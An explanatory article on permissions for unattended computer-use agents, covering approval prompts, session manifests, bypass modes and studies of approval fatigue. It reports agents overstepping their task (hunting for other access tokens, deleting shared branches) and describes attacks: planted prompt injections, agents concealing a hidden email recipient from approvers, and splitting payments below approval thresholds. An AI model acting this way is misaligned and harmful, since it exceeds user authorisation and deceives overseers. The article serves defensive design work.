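# Approval prompts, session manifests and bypassed consent: authorising unattended AI agents on a user's computer

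## What does an unattended agent need permission for, and what can go wrong?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer's apps, browser and files. It reads the screen or interface and issues clicks, keystrokes and tool calls (structured commands to a program, such as an instruction to open a file). These agents now run on ordinary desktop computers. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, a guide to the ChatGPT desktop app, lists uses such as finding over-budget categories in a spreadsheet, reading an internal dashboard and filling out a form on a site where the user has already signed in.

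An agent is unattended when nobody is present to answer a question before its next action. Its user has to decide in advance what the agent may access or change, and software has to enforce that decision.

A bookkeeper might give an agent a nightly job. The agent opens a supplier's web portal in a browser where the bookkeeper is already signed in, downloads the new invoices, enters their totals in a spreadsheet app and saves the file to one folder. One night, while the bookkeeper is asleep, the agent downloads an invoice containing planted instructions to send the data elsewhere. Whether the data leaves the computer depends partly on how the model treats those instructions and partly on what the agent has permission to do.

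### How the agent works

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most such agents share. The agent captures a screenshot or the underlying structure of a page. The model reasons about what to do next from this, the task and the record of earlier steps. It then emits a command, such as a click or text to type, and a separate program executes it. The agent observes the result and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

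The model therefore never moves the mouse itself. Software called the runtime carries out each call and can refuse it. Unlike a rule in the model's instructions, which works only if the model follows it, a rule in the runtime applies whatever the model has concluded from the screen. Cua's *Set permissions*, the documentation of one such runtime, describes an authorisation check that every call must pass before it reaches the desktop. The program that launches the runtime configures the check at startup, and the agent cannot change it with a tool call. The runtime is also built to fail closed, meaning it refuses when a rule, a file or an answer is missing. For example, it does not start if someone switches on a mode but leaves out the setting that must accompany it. Cua acknowledges that the check does not cover other programs running under the same user account.

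The agent's access comes largely from the browser. After a person signs in to a site, the browser stores cookies, which are small pieces of data it sends back with each later request so that the site recognises the account. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookies. Jones and colleagues at Microsoft assume in their threat model that a typical agent runs inside the user's trusted session and does not have to sign in again between tasks. They add that the services it connects to cannot reliably tell its actions from the user's. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to the Codex app's feature of that name, similarly warns users that sites may treat the agent's approved clicks and form submissions as coming from their account.

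Whether an agent inherits all of the user's sign-ins depends on how the product is designed. ChatGPT can work in the user's regular Chrome or in its own browser, which keeps separate browser state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Cua's default mode lets an agent use an isolated browser without asking, but requires a specific grant before the agent attaches to a logged-in profile. For the invoice job, an isolated browser might hold only a session at the supplier's portal, while the bookkeeper's everyday browser may also be signed in to email, payroll and the bank.

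### Three layers of permission

Three sets of rules limit the agent's access to the invoice data: those of the operating system, the agent product, and the sites and services the agent uses.

On a Mac, an agent that works in desktop apps needs two operating-system permissions. Screen Recording lets an app read the contents of the display. Accessibility, which exists for assistive technology, lets an app "control the Mac", according to Apple's list of privacy settings for managed computers. Both are nearly all-or-nothing. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes an on/off switch for each app, and warns that turning it on also gives the app access to contacts, calendar and other information. Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* describes a similar switch, except that a user may let an app record audio alone. The bookkeeper cannot use these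 switches to give the agent access to the spreadsheet app but not the mail app.

macOS has other controls that the two permissions do not override, so heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* slightly overstates their reach when it says that an app with both can fundamentally do anything on the computer. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) distinguishes these controls. Ordinary file permissions are set on each file or folder and apply to every app. System Integrity Protection protects system files even from the most privileged account. Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the system behind the privacy switches, also controls each app's access to folders such as Documents and Downloads.

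TCC traces each request back to a responsible app, so a helper program normally runs under its parent's grants, and a command typed in Terminal runs under Terminal's. TCC also lets an app write to a protected folder if the user either consents in a prompt or shows intent by choosing the folder in a save dialog. If an agent operates the save dialog through Accessibility, TCC would presumably treat the agent's choice as the user's intent, even with nobody at the keyboard.

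Apple has made it harder to grant Accessibility permission without the user's involvement. Organisations could previously grant it through a managed profile they installed on employees' Macs, but Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, a set of pre-release notes, records that macOS 27 removes this option. Organisations can instead propose default permissions, which the user accepts or postpones in a single prompt when the app first opens. The user still has to agree once, but that agreement covers control of the Mac in general and contains nothing about invoices.

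Any narrower limit on apps has to come from the next layer, the agent product. In Codex, the macOS permissions let the agent see and operate apps, while Codex's own approvals determine which apps it may use. The product also has to protect its own rules from the agent. OpenAI bars Codex from automating terminal apps or Codex itself, because doing so could bypass its security policies. It also bars Codex from approving macOS security and privacy prompts.

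Sites and services control the third layer. A supplier's portal can give an account read-only rights, or demand a fresh password before anyone changes the bank details. It can also set terms for automated visitors, although whether those terms can be enforced against an agent sent by a user is unsettled. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, vacated a preliminary injunction that had stopped an agent from the AI company Perplexity from buying goods on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court reasoned that the user accesses the site, by means of the agent. The court left the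 ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such traffic, which is a broad reading of a decision about a preliminary injunction.

Each layer has different information. macOS has a record that the agent's app has the Accessibility permission. The portal receives requests from the bookkeeper's account. Only the agent product has the task, so unless it passes the task on, no other layer can compare an action with what the bookkeeper asked for.

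### Four reasons for a dangerous action

An agent can do damage even when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and illustrates them with incidents from an internal log.

One risk is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. In one logged case, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which could have belonged to different work. An agent doing the invoice job could do something similar if the portal's session expires and there is a password in a notes file. Anthropic considers such behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving but exceeds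 what the user authorised.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy or, in the bookkeeper's case, mistake last month's finished accounts for a draft and overwrite them. Honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic's log includes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. The company classifies this as overeagerness, though it would also fit the definition of an honest mistake.

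The third reason is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When its Claude 4.6 models were in use, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice but evaluated each new model for it.

The log comes from one company's engineers and concerns coding, so it shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often they would happen with a bookkeeping agent. Its practical lesson carries over more easily. Anthropic observes that the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. A check on actions can do this without establishing why the agent proposed one, but it must establish what the user authorised, and that can be hard when the instruction was as loose as "clean up old branches". An action is overreach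 if it goes beyond what the user's task authorised. Emailing the invoice data to a stranger is therefore overreach whether planted text prompted it or the agent mistook the stranger for a colleague who needed a copy.

### Planted text and the confused deputy

The planted invoice is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a page, file or message and treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, calls this the primary new threat facing all browsers with agents. Parker notes that it can appear in malicious sites, third-party content embedded in a page, and user-written material such as reviews. Jones and colleagues point out that an agent that reads screenshots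 can also take instructions from the rendered image, and that a filter that inspects only the page's text would miss them.

Developers usually measure an agent's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Google runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and uses this rate to judge each engineering change, according to Parker. Reducing the rate to zero is harder. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses defences such as detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking which text is data. It argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. The model receives both the bookkeeper's request and the supplier's invoice as text to read.

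The centre recommends treating such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the post's author as saying that developers should try to reduce the risk and its impact, and that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For the invoice job, the consequences of a successful injection therefore matter as much as its likelihood.

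The deputy comes from an older computing problem, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy* through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had a licence to write in a system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

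Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. The obvious repairs fail because a list of forbidden file names would need changing whenever a sensitive file appeared, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators. His solution was the capability, which identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output must give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file cannot supply one for that file.

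*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies the diagnosis to browser agents. In its study, test agents approved access to accounts that were never mentioned in their tasks. The agent uses the authority of the signed-in session on a target supplied by the page, and nothing checks that the two belong together. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also named the wrong file, whereas here the bookkeeper makes an innocent request and a third party chooses the target.

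Browsers normally keep such parties apart by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web page's address (for example, https://app.example.com). A script from one origin cannot read pages from another. An agent can read a page on one origin and then act on another, so it becomes a channel between sites that the browser otherwise separates. Parker considers this especially serious in a browser on the user's own computer, where data from logged-in sites is exposed.

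A destination is any origin, folder, recipient or account to which the agent can send or write data. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper chose the spreadsheet and one folder. If the agent accepts the other destination proposed in the planted text, it sends the data there on the bookkeeper's authority, perhaps through an email account open in the same browser.

### Three ways to authorise the job

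The main designs differ in when, if ever, a person rules on the apps and destinations involved.

An approval prompt is a request, made while the agent is running, for a person to allow or deny one action or access to one resource. The person can often turn an approval into a standing grant, such as "Always allow" for an app, which continues to apply without another prompt.

A session manifest lists the tools, apps, origins and folders an agent may use. The user approves it before the session starts. The runtime then checks each call against the manifest and denies anything not listed without prompting the user, so the job can run while the user is away.

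Bypass mode lets the agent act without approval prompts or automated review. The only remaining limits are those that the operating system and the sites enforce, and any fixed prohibitions the vendor has built into the product.

Many products now also offer an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. A single product may offer several of these options. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists manual approval, automatic approval with a safety check on each action, and a mode that skips all approvals. Cua's runtime has a mode that limits unattended agents to a manifest and an unrestricted mode for disposable or fully trusted machines.

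## How do approval prompts work, and what do they stop?

With an approval prompt, the runtime holds a call the model proposes, asks the user, and runs it only if the user agrees. Because the runtime asks during the job, the bookkeeper doesn't have to predict every app and site the agent will need. The protection depends on how much one "yes" covers and how long it lasts. It might cover a single action or everything the agent does in an app or website, and it might last for a moment, for a session or indefinitely.

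### How much one approval covers

Codex asks before it uses each new app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to grant standing permission. OpenAI adds that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions, a weaker commitment than the one about apps. Codex cannot operate terminals, its own app or macOS privacy prompts, whatever the user approves. It also cannot authenticate as an administrator.

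Website approvals have different terms. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, which covers macOS and Windows, an ordinary website approval lasts for one turn (the agent's work on a single message from the user) or one thread (the whole conversation). A user can also save "Always allow" for a site, or save approval for a capability, such as uploading files, across all sites. An organisation's administrators can forbid saved approvals, and a user's approval cannot override an administrator's block.

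For files and shell commands, Codex combines prompts with a sandbox, a limit that the operating system enforces on what the agent's commands can reach. In the usual setup described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files in its working folder freely but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. It also always asks before it calls a connected tool labelled "destructive", but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer having applied the label. The sandbox does not confine desktop apps, so an agent that would need permission to write to a folder with a command might be able to save a file there through an approved spreadsheet app.

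OpenAI has since merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, where a setting lets the agent control "any app". A journalist turned this setting on for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* and watched the agent operate Spotify, Adobe InDesign and the Mac App Store. Under the default permissions, ChatGPT still asked before it opened apps or wrote files, "to an almost irritating level". A user can therefore let the agent control any app and still get many prompts about individual actions.

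Claude Code's approvals for desktop apps expire. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a prompt that lists the apps Claude would control, any extra access it would get, such as the clipboard, and how many other apps it would hide while it works. The user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny". According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the approval expires after 30 minutes if the session began in Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from elsewhere.

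Claude Code also fixes what the agent can do in an approved app, and the user cannot change these levels:

- In browsers and trading platforms, Claude can only view the screen.
- In terminals and IDEs (programs for writing code), it can click and scroll but not type.
- In all other apps, it has full control, including typing, dragging and keyboard shortcuts.

The restriction on browsers steers web work towards Claude's dedicated browser tools, which have their own permissions for each site. But "all other apps" is a broad category that includes Finder, the Mac's file manager, and the prompt for Finder warns that it can read or write any file. Anthropic's guidance on trading apps is inconsistent. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the company's guide to its tool for general office work, lists them as blocked by default rather than view-only.

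Google's agent in Chrome asks mainly about sensitive steps. According to Parker, Chrome checks each destination against a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and asks the user before the agent visits one. It also asks before the agent signs in through Google Password Manager, which never gives the model the password. Before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause". A list lookup gives the same result however persuasive a page is, but deciding whether an action is consequential takes judgement, which can be wrong.

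The longer current list in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* adds confirmations before the agent starts a task, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. The agent may also hand control back so that the user can finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google says only that the agent "aims to ask", and warns that it might complete a purchase without permission. Chrome's limits on which origins the agent may reach are a separate mechanism, closer to a session manifest.

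### What a prompt stops in the invoice job

Suppose the bookkeeper stays at the desk for a trial run and has approved only the spreadsheet app and the supplier's portal. The agent downloads the invoice with the planted instructions and tries to open the mail app. The runtime shows an approval prompt, even if the model fails to recognise the attack. This job would not normally need a mail app, so the bookkeeper has a reason to refuse. If they do, the data does not leave by email.

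The mail app might already have approval, though. Perhaps the bookkeeper chose "Always allow" last week when the agent emailed a summary to the accountant. That approval covers the whole app, not just that message, so the agent can also email a stranger. The spreadsheet app may have its own sharing feature, which the bookkeeper approved along with the rest of the app. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the guide to a smaller Mac product, describes approval for an app window. That is narrower, but a window for composing email still has a recipient field and a send button.

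An approved app can also open one the user never approved. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an approved email app, which might open in Chrome. The company can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Merely opening a link can leak data, because a web address can contain information. For this reason, Chrome restricts addresses that the model generates to known public ones, according to Parker. Similarly, Claude cannot directly control an app on the user's denied list, but Anthropic says it may still affect that app through an allowed one.

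Some products therefore ask again before certain actions, even within a resource the user has already approved. Anthropic says Claude's Chrome extension still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation on a site with "Always allow" status. In the browser built into Claude's desktop app, automated classifiers check clicks and typing on external sites. A flagged action triggers a prompt whatever the session's permission mode.

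Another approach is to separate reading from writing. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Allow read actions" option for connected services, which lets ChatGPT read information, but not make changes, without asking. If the email account had that setting, the agent would need permission to send the invoice data through that connection. Reading can still cause harm, because an instruction planted in an email can redirect what the agent does in another app, where it may have permission to write.

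### How "Always allow" turns into a manifest

The user chooses "Always allow" with one job in mind, but the approval applies to all later jobs too. The bookkeeper might approve the spreadsheet app for invoices in March, the mail app for payment reminders in April and a file-sharing app for the auditor in May. By June, the invoice job can use all three without triggering a prompt. The saved approvals now work like a session manifest, except that the bookkeeper approved each app separately and never considered whether to allow them all together.

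Access to the accounts and access to email can be riskier together than separately. An agent with both can email confidential accounts to someone outside the business, but the bookkeeper saw no prompt about that risk.

Users can shorten the list. OpenAI tells them to check "Always-allowed apps" in the settings and remove access they no longer need. Anthropic's Chrome extension has a similar list of approved sites, along with a history of permissions. In both cases a saved approval stays in force until someone removes it, so users have to remember to check the settings. An organisation that forbids saved approvals avoids the build-up but gets more prompts. Claude Code's session approvals also avoid it, at least for desktop apps, because each session starts with an empty list.

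### What makes an approval meaningful

Even a narrow prompt is of little use if the agent can answer it, or if something other than the approved action runs afterwards. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) draws on European payment rules, which tie the code that authorises a payment to its amount and payee so that nobody can use it for a different payment. The paper applies the same idea to agents. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. The paper develops these conditions into seven properties and presents a reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), built to test them.

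The approval has to come from somewhere the agent cannot reach. If the agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, anyone who can post there may be able to answer. A computer-use agent also controls the mouse, so it could click the approval button itself. OpenAI's ban on Codex operating its own app presumably prevents this. Anthropic excludes the terminal window that shows Claude Code's prompts from the screenshots Claude receives. It also intercepts the Esc key, which the user presses to stop the agent, so that planted text cannot make Claude use the key to dismiss a dialog.

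The approval should also name the exact effect. In ASU, the agent sends each proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway writes a standard description of the call, including the tool, its arguments and every recipient. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any detail of the description changes. If the policy requires approval, the user's phone shows the details and signs a message containing the digest with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the phone. The gateway executes the description it stored, rather than whatever the agent sends next. If the agent submits a different call, its digest doesn't match the signed one and nothing runs.

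Kodathala and colleagues tested four scripted attacks that changed or reused an action after approval. All four succeeded every time when the user had approved a whole run or session, and none succeeded against ASU.

An app prompt in Codex or Claude Code falls short of this standard by design, because it names where the agent may act but not what it will do there. Exact approval would also be harder to provide for an agent that works by clicking. A gateway can list the recipient in a structured command to send an email, but a click is only a position on the screen, and its effect depends on what is there. One design for browsers, the Verifiable Action Card, reconstructs the request from the browser's actual action and checks it again just before the action goes ahead.

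Trusted code also needs to write the text that the user reads. A compromised agent that describes its own action can leave out the harmful part. ASU's software builds the approval card from Δ, makes invisible characters visible and puts all recipients in the title. The agent can add an explanation, which appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

Approvals should normally expire after one use. ASU also offers a standing grant called "allow similar", which has much tighter limits than "Always allow" for an app. Recipients, accounts, folders and web addresses stay fixed, but the grant can let the amount vary up to a cap or the text vary up to a certain length. It also has an expiry and a maximum number of uses. The bookkeeper could use this grant to let the agent email the accountant five times in one session without also allowing emails to other recipients.

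Approval systems also need to limit how often the agent can ask, or it can repeat its requests until the user gives in. ASU allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals.

Developers do not get most of these protections by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks and tools for building agents. They could test whether approvals were tied to specific actions in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed. They could test seven mechanisms for a limit on repeated requests within a run, and none had one. In five frameworks, a single turn by the model produced 20 pending approvals. The audit did not cover Claude Code or Codex's command-line tool, so it does not show whether either product has these failures.

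### How much a trusted card helps

The clearest evidence for trusted text comes from an experiment with automated approvers. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models from nine vendors the user's original request and asked them to approve or refuse an agent's action. The test cases were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. The models saw each case in three forms: the agent's own description, a trusted card with the agent's explanation attached, and a trusted card alone. Repeated runs produced 6,120 decisions in total.

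The models refused 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted card with the explanation. Every model improved, with individual refusal rates of 13% to 52% on the description and 90% to 100% on the card.

One example shows why the difference was so large. The user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent did so but added a hidden copy to another address. Its description left out the copy but was otherwise accurate. All 15 models approved the description, but all 15 refused the card because it listed both recipients. The card helped least when the agent had visibly swapped one detail for another, such as a similar-looking recipient, because some models accepted a plausible substitute. The models still refused 88% of those attacks.

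The card also caused false refusals. The models approved every harmless request when they judged by the agent's description, but refused 16% when they judged by the card. Most of these refusals came from the test's design. Many messages contained placeholder text instead of real content, and this text appeared on the card but not in the description. The models cited it in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards. Without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%, although 11 harmless requests are too few to predict how often a deployed reviewer would block legitimate work. The placeholder text explains little of the improvement on attacks. Even if every refusal that cited it were counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks.

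The study simulated human approvers, using assumptions about what they would notice, and did not test real people. One set of simulations replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with an agent that described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, the rate fell to 3% for an approver who compared the whole card with the task, which is better than any real person would do.

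The card made no difference to a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. The 15 language models, however, made almost the same decisions with the explanation as without it. Evidence from people is still needed on how often they approve such requests and whether they read the card or the explanation. Until then, leaving the explanation out would be the cautious choice.

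Asking for approval on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over using a trusted card on the agent's own machine. The paper points out that its simulated agent never took control of the machine's display, so the phone had nothing to protect against. That limitation matters more for a computer-use agent, which operates the display. A prompt on the same screen is safe only while the runtime keeps the agent away from it.

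The simulations also illustrate the risk of standing grants. In one attack, the agent tried to use its permission for routine status emails to email a new recipient. Offering "allow similar" reduced the attack's success rate from 0.20 to zero when the approver was reasonably attentive, but raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 when the approver was careless, because one careless approval also covered later uses. These figures depend on the assumed error rates, but a careless approval would carry over to later uses in the same way under "Always allow".

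Limits on requests helped less than might be expected. When the agent could make up to 30 different attack requests in a session, the attentive approver eventually accepted one in every trial. With ASU's limits on, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The limits give the attacker fewer chances, but the approver can still mistakenly accept one of the remaining requests.

An approval prompt cannot stop an action that doesn't trigger it. In one scenario, the agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each below the amount that required approval. Adding a limit on the combined total cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. In a simulation where the approver grew more likely to say yes with each prompt, 35% of attacks got through when every action required approval, compared with 31% when prompts covered only amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that got through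 the narrower set of prompts used actions that no longer required one.

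## Do people catch the dangerous request?

The designers had to assume how often their simulated approvers would miss attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with real people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts, and 13.6% of the testers refused it.

### The swapped prompt

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

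Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer, judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them (89%), while the testers refused 143. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused. The other two figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

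Having a person check after the reviewer would have added little protection here. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Someone who saw only a few prompts might read them more carefully than these testers did.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company does not report whether it timed the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click.

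Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran the experiment to decide whether auto mode was safe enough to become the default, and published the result to support that change. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they had less reason to stop than a bookkeeper who sees a request to delete the firm's accounts. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would have raised the refusal rate.

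Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

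The reviewer's 89% catch rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer on harder requests, where the user's aim is clear but the intended scope or the level of risk is not. In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task. Willison (2026) accepts that the reviewer is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. His blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the same title as Anthropic's.

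People can do much better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulation in which participants who ruled on every action stopped about 60% of the overreach. Each participant ruled on only 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. People who keep finding things to object to have a reason to keep reading, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous prompt in a whole session.

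People can also miss faults when they check an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When faulty code passed the supplied checks, participants found and fixed the problem in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A user's assurance that the work looks fine is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

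Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, and seeing one seems to have made them more vigilant, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these groups are small. Skill in Python was associated with better detection, but experience with agents was not. By analogy, the bookkeeper's knowledge of the accounts may help more than months of practice with the agent.

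### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use; it had earlier reported 93%. The company takes the figure as a sign that many people click reflexively. That may well be true, but the rate alone cannot establish it, because if one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99% of them.

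*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it from real internal work. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Software does not get bored, so the high approval rate mostly reflects how few of the real requests were dangerous. To find out whether an approver is paying attention, someone has to include a request known to be bad, as Anthropic's experiment did.

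Microsoft faced a similar question in 2008 over Windows Vista, which asked users to approve system-level changes. In *User Account Control*, Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, reports that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after an update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. A lab study gave stronger grounds for concern because only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts, 83% could give those details. Microsoft planned to make the prompts clearer and show fewer of them.

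Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the people they surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Later versions ask while the app is running. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and questioned them immediately after their decisions (*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, 2017). Participants accepted 84% of requests and were comfortable with 90% of those approvals.

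*A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,719 people in ten countries and regions and found that they were more than twice as likely to deny a request they did not expect. An explanation from the app roughly halved the denial rate, so a compromised agent that writes its own explanation could make users more likely to approve a dangerous request.

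The most direct field evidence that people drift towards approving requests comes from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while the average number of code comments fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people did not rise over the same months.

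Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure whether the agents had improved, so reviewers may instead have had good reason to trust them.

### Why people say yes

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews with software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

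Deadlines also lead people to check less. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they tested the result and shipped it without reading any of the agent's work. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

Some people approve requests because they expect mistakes to do little harm. One interviewee relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. Others paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, and 82% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers were in such an environment, so some of them may have been less careful for the same reason.

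This reasoning works for damage that can be undone. If the agent overwrites the invoice spreadsheet, the bookkeeper can restore last night's copy, but no backup can undo the agent emailing invoice data to a stranger. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the person may only have been tired or in a hurry. A product that offers "Always allow" after several approvals risks turning those hasty or tired decisions into a permanent permission.

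The study relies on volunteers' self-reports, which may be too favourable. Seventy per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, although the two groups were different.

Reading a prompt carefully does not always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 31 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved uninformative prompts, which show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

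### Fewer, larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it begins work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, and it describes the work in terms they care about, whereas with a permission prompt they are interrupted while doing something else and asked to approve one technical step.

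The contrast is evidence that testers engaged with the plans, but not necessarily evidence of safety. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or because the agent misunderstood the assignment. Anthropic did not hide a dangerous step in a plan, so its experiment cannot show whether testers would have spotted one.

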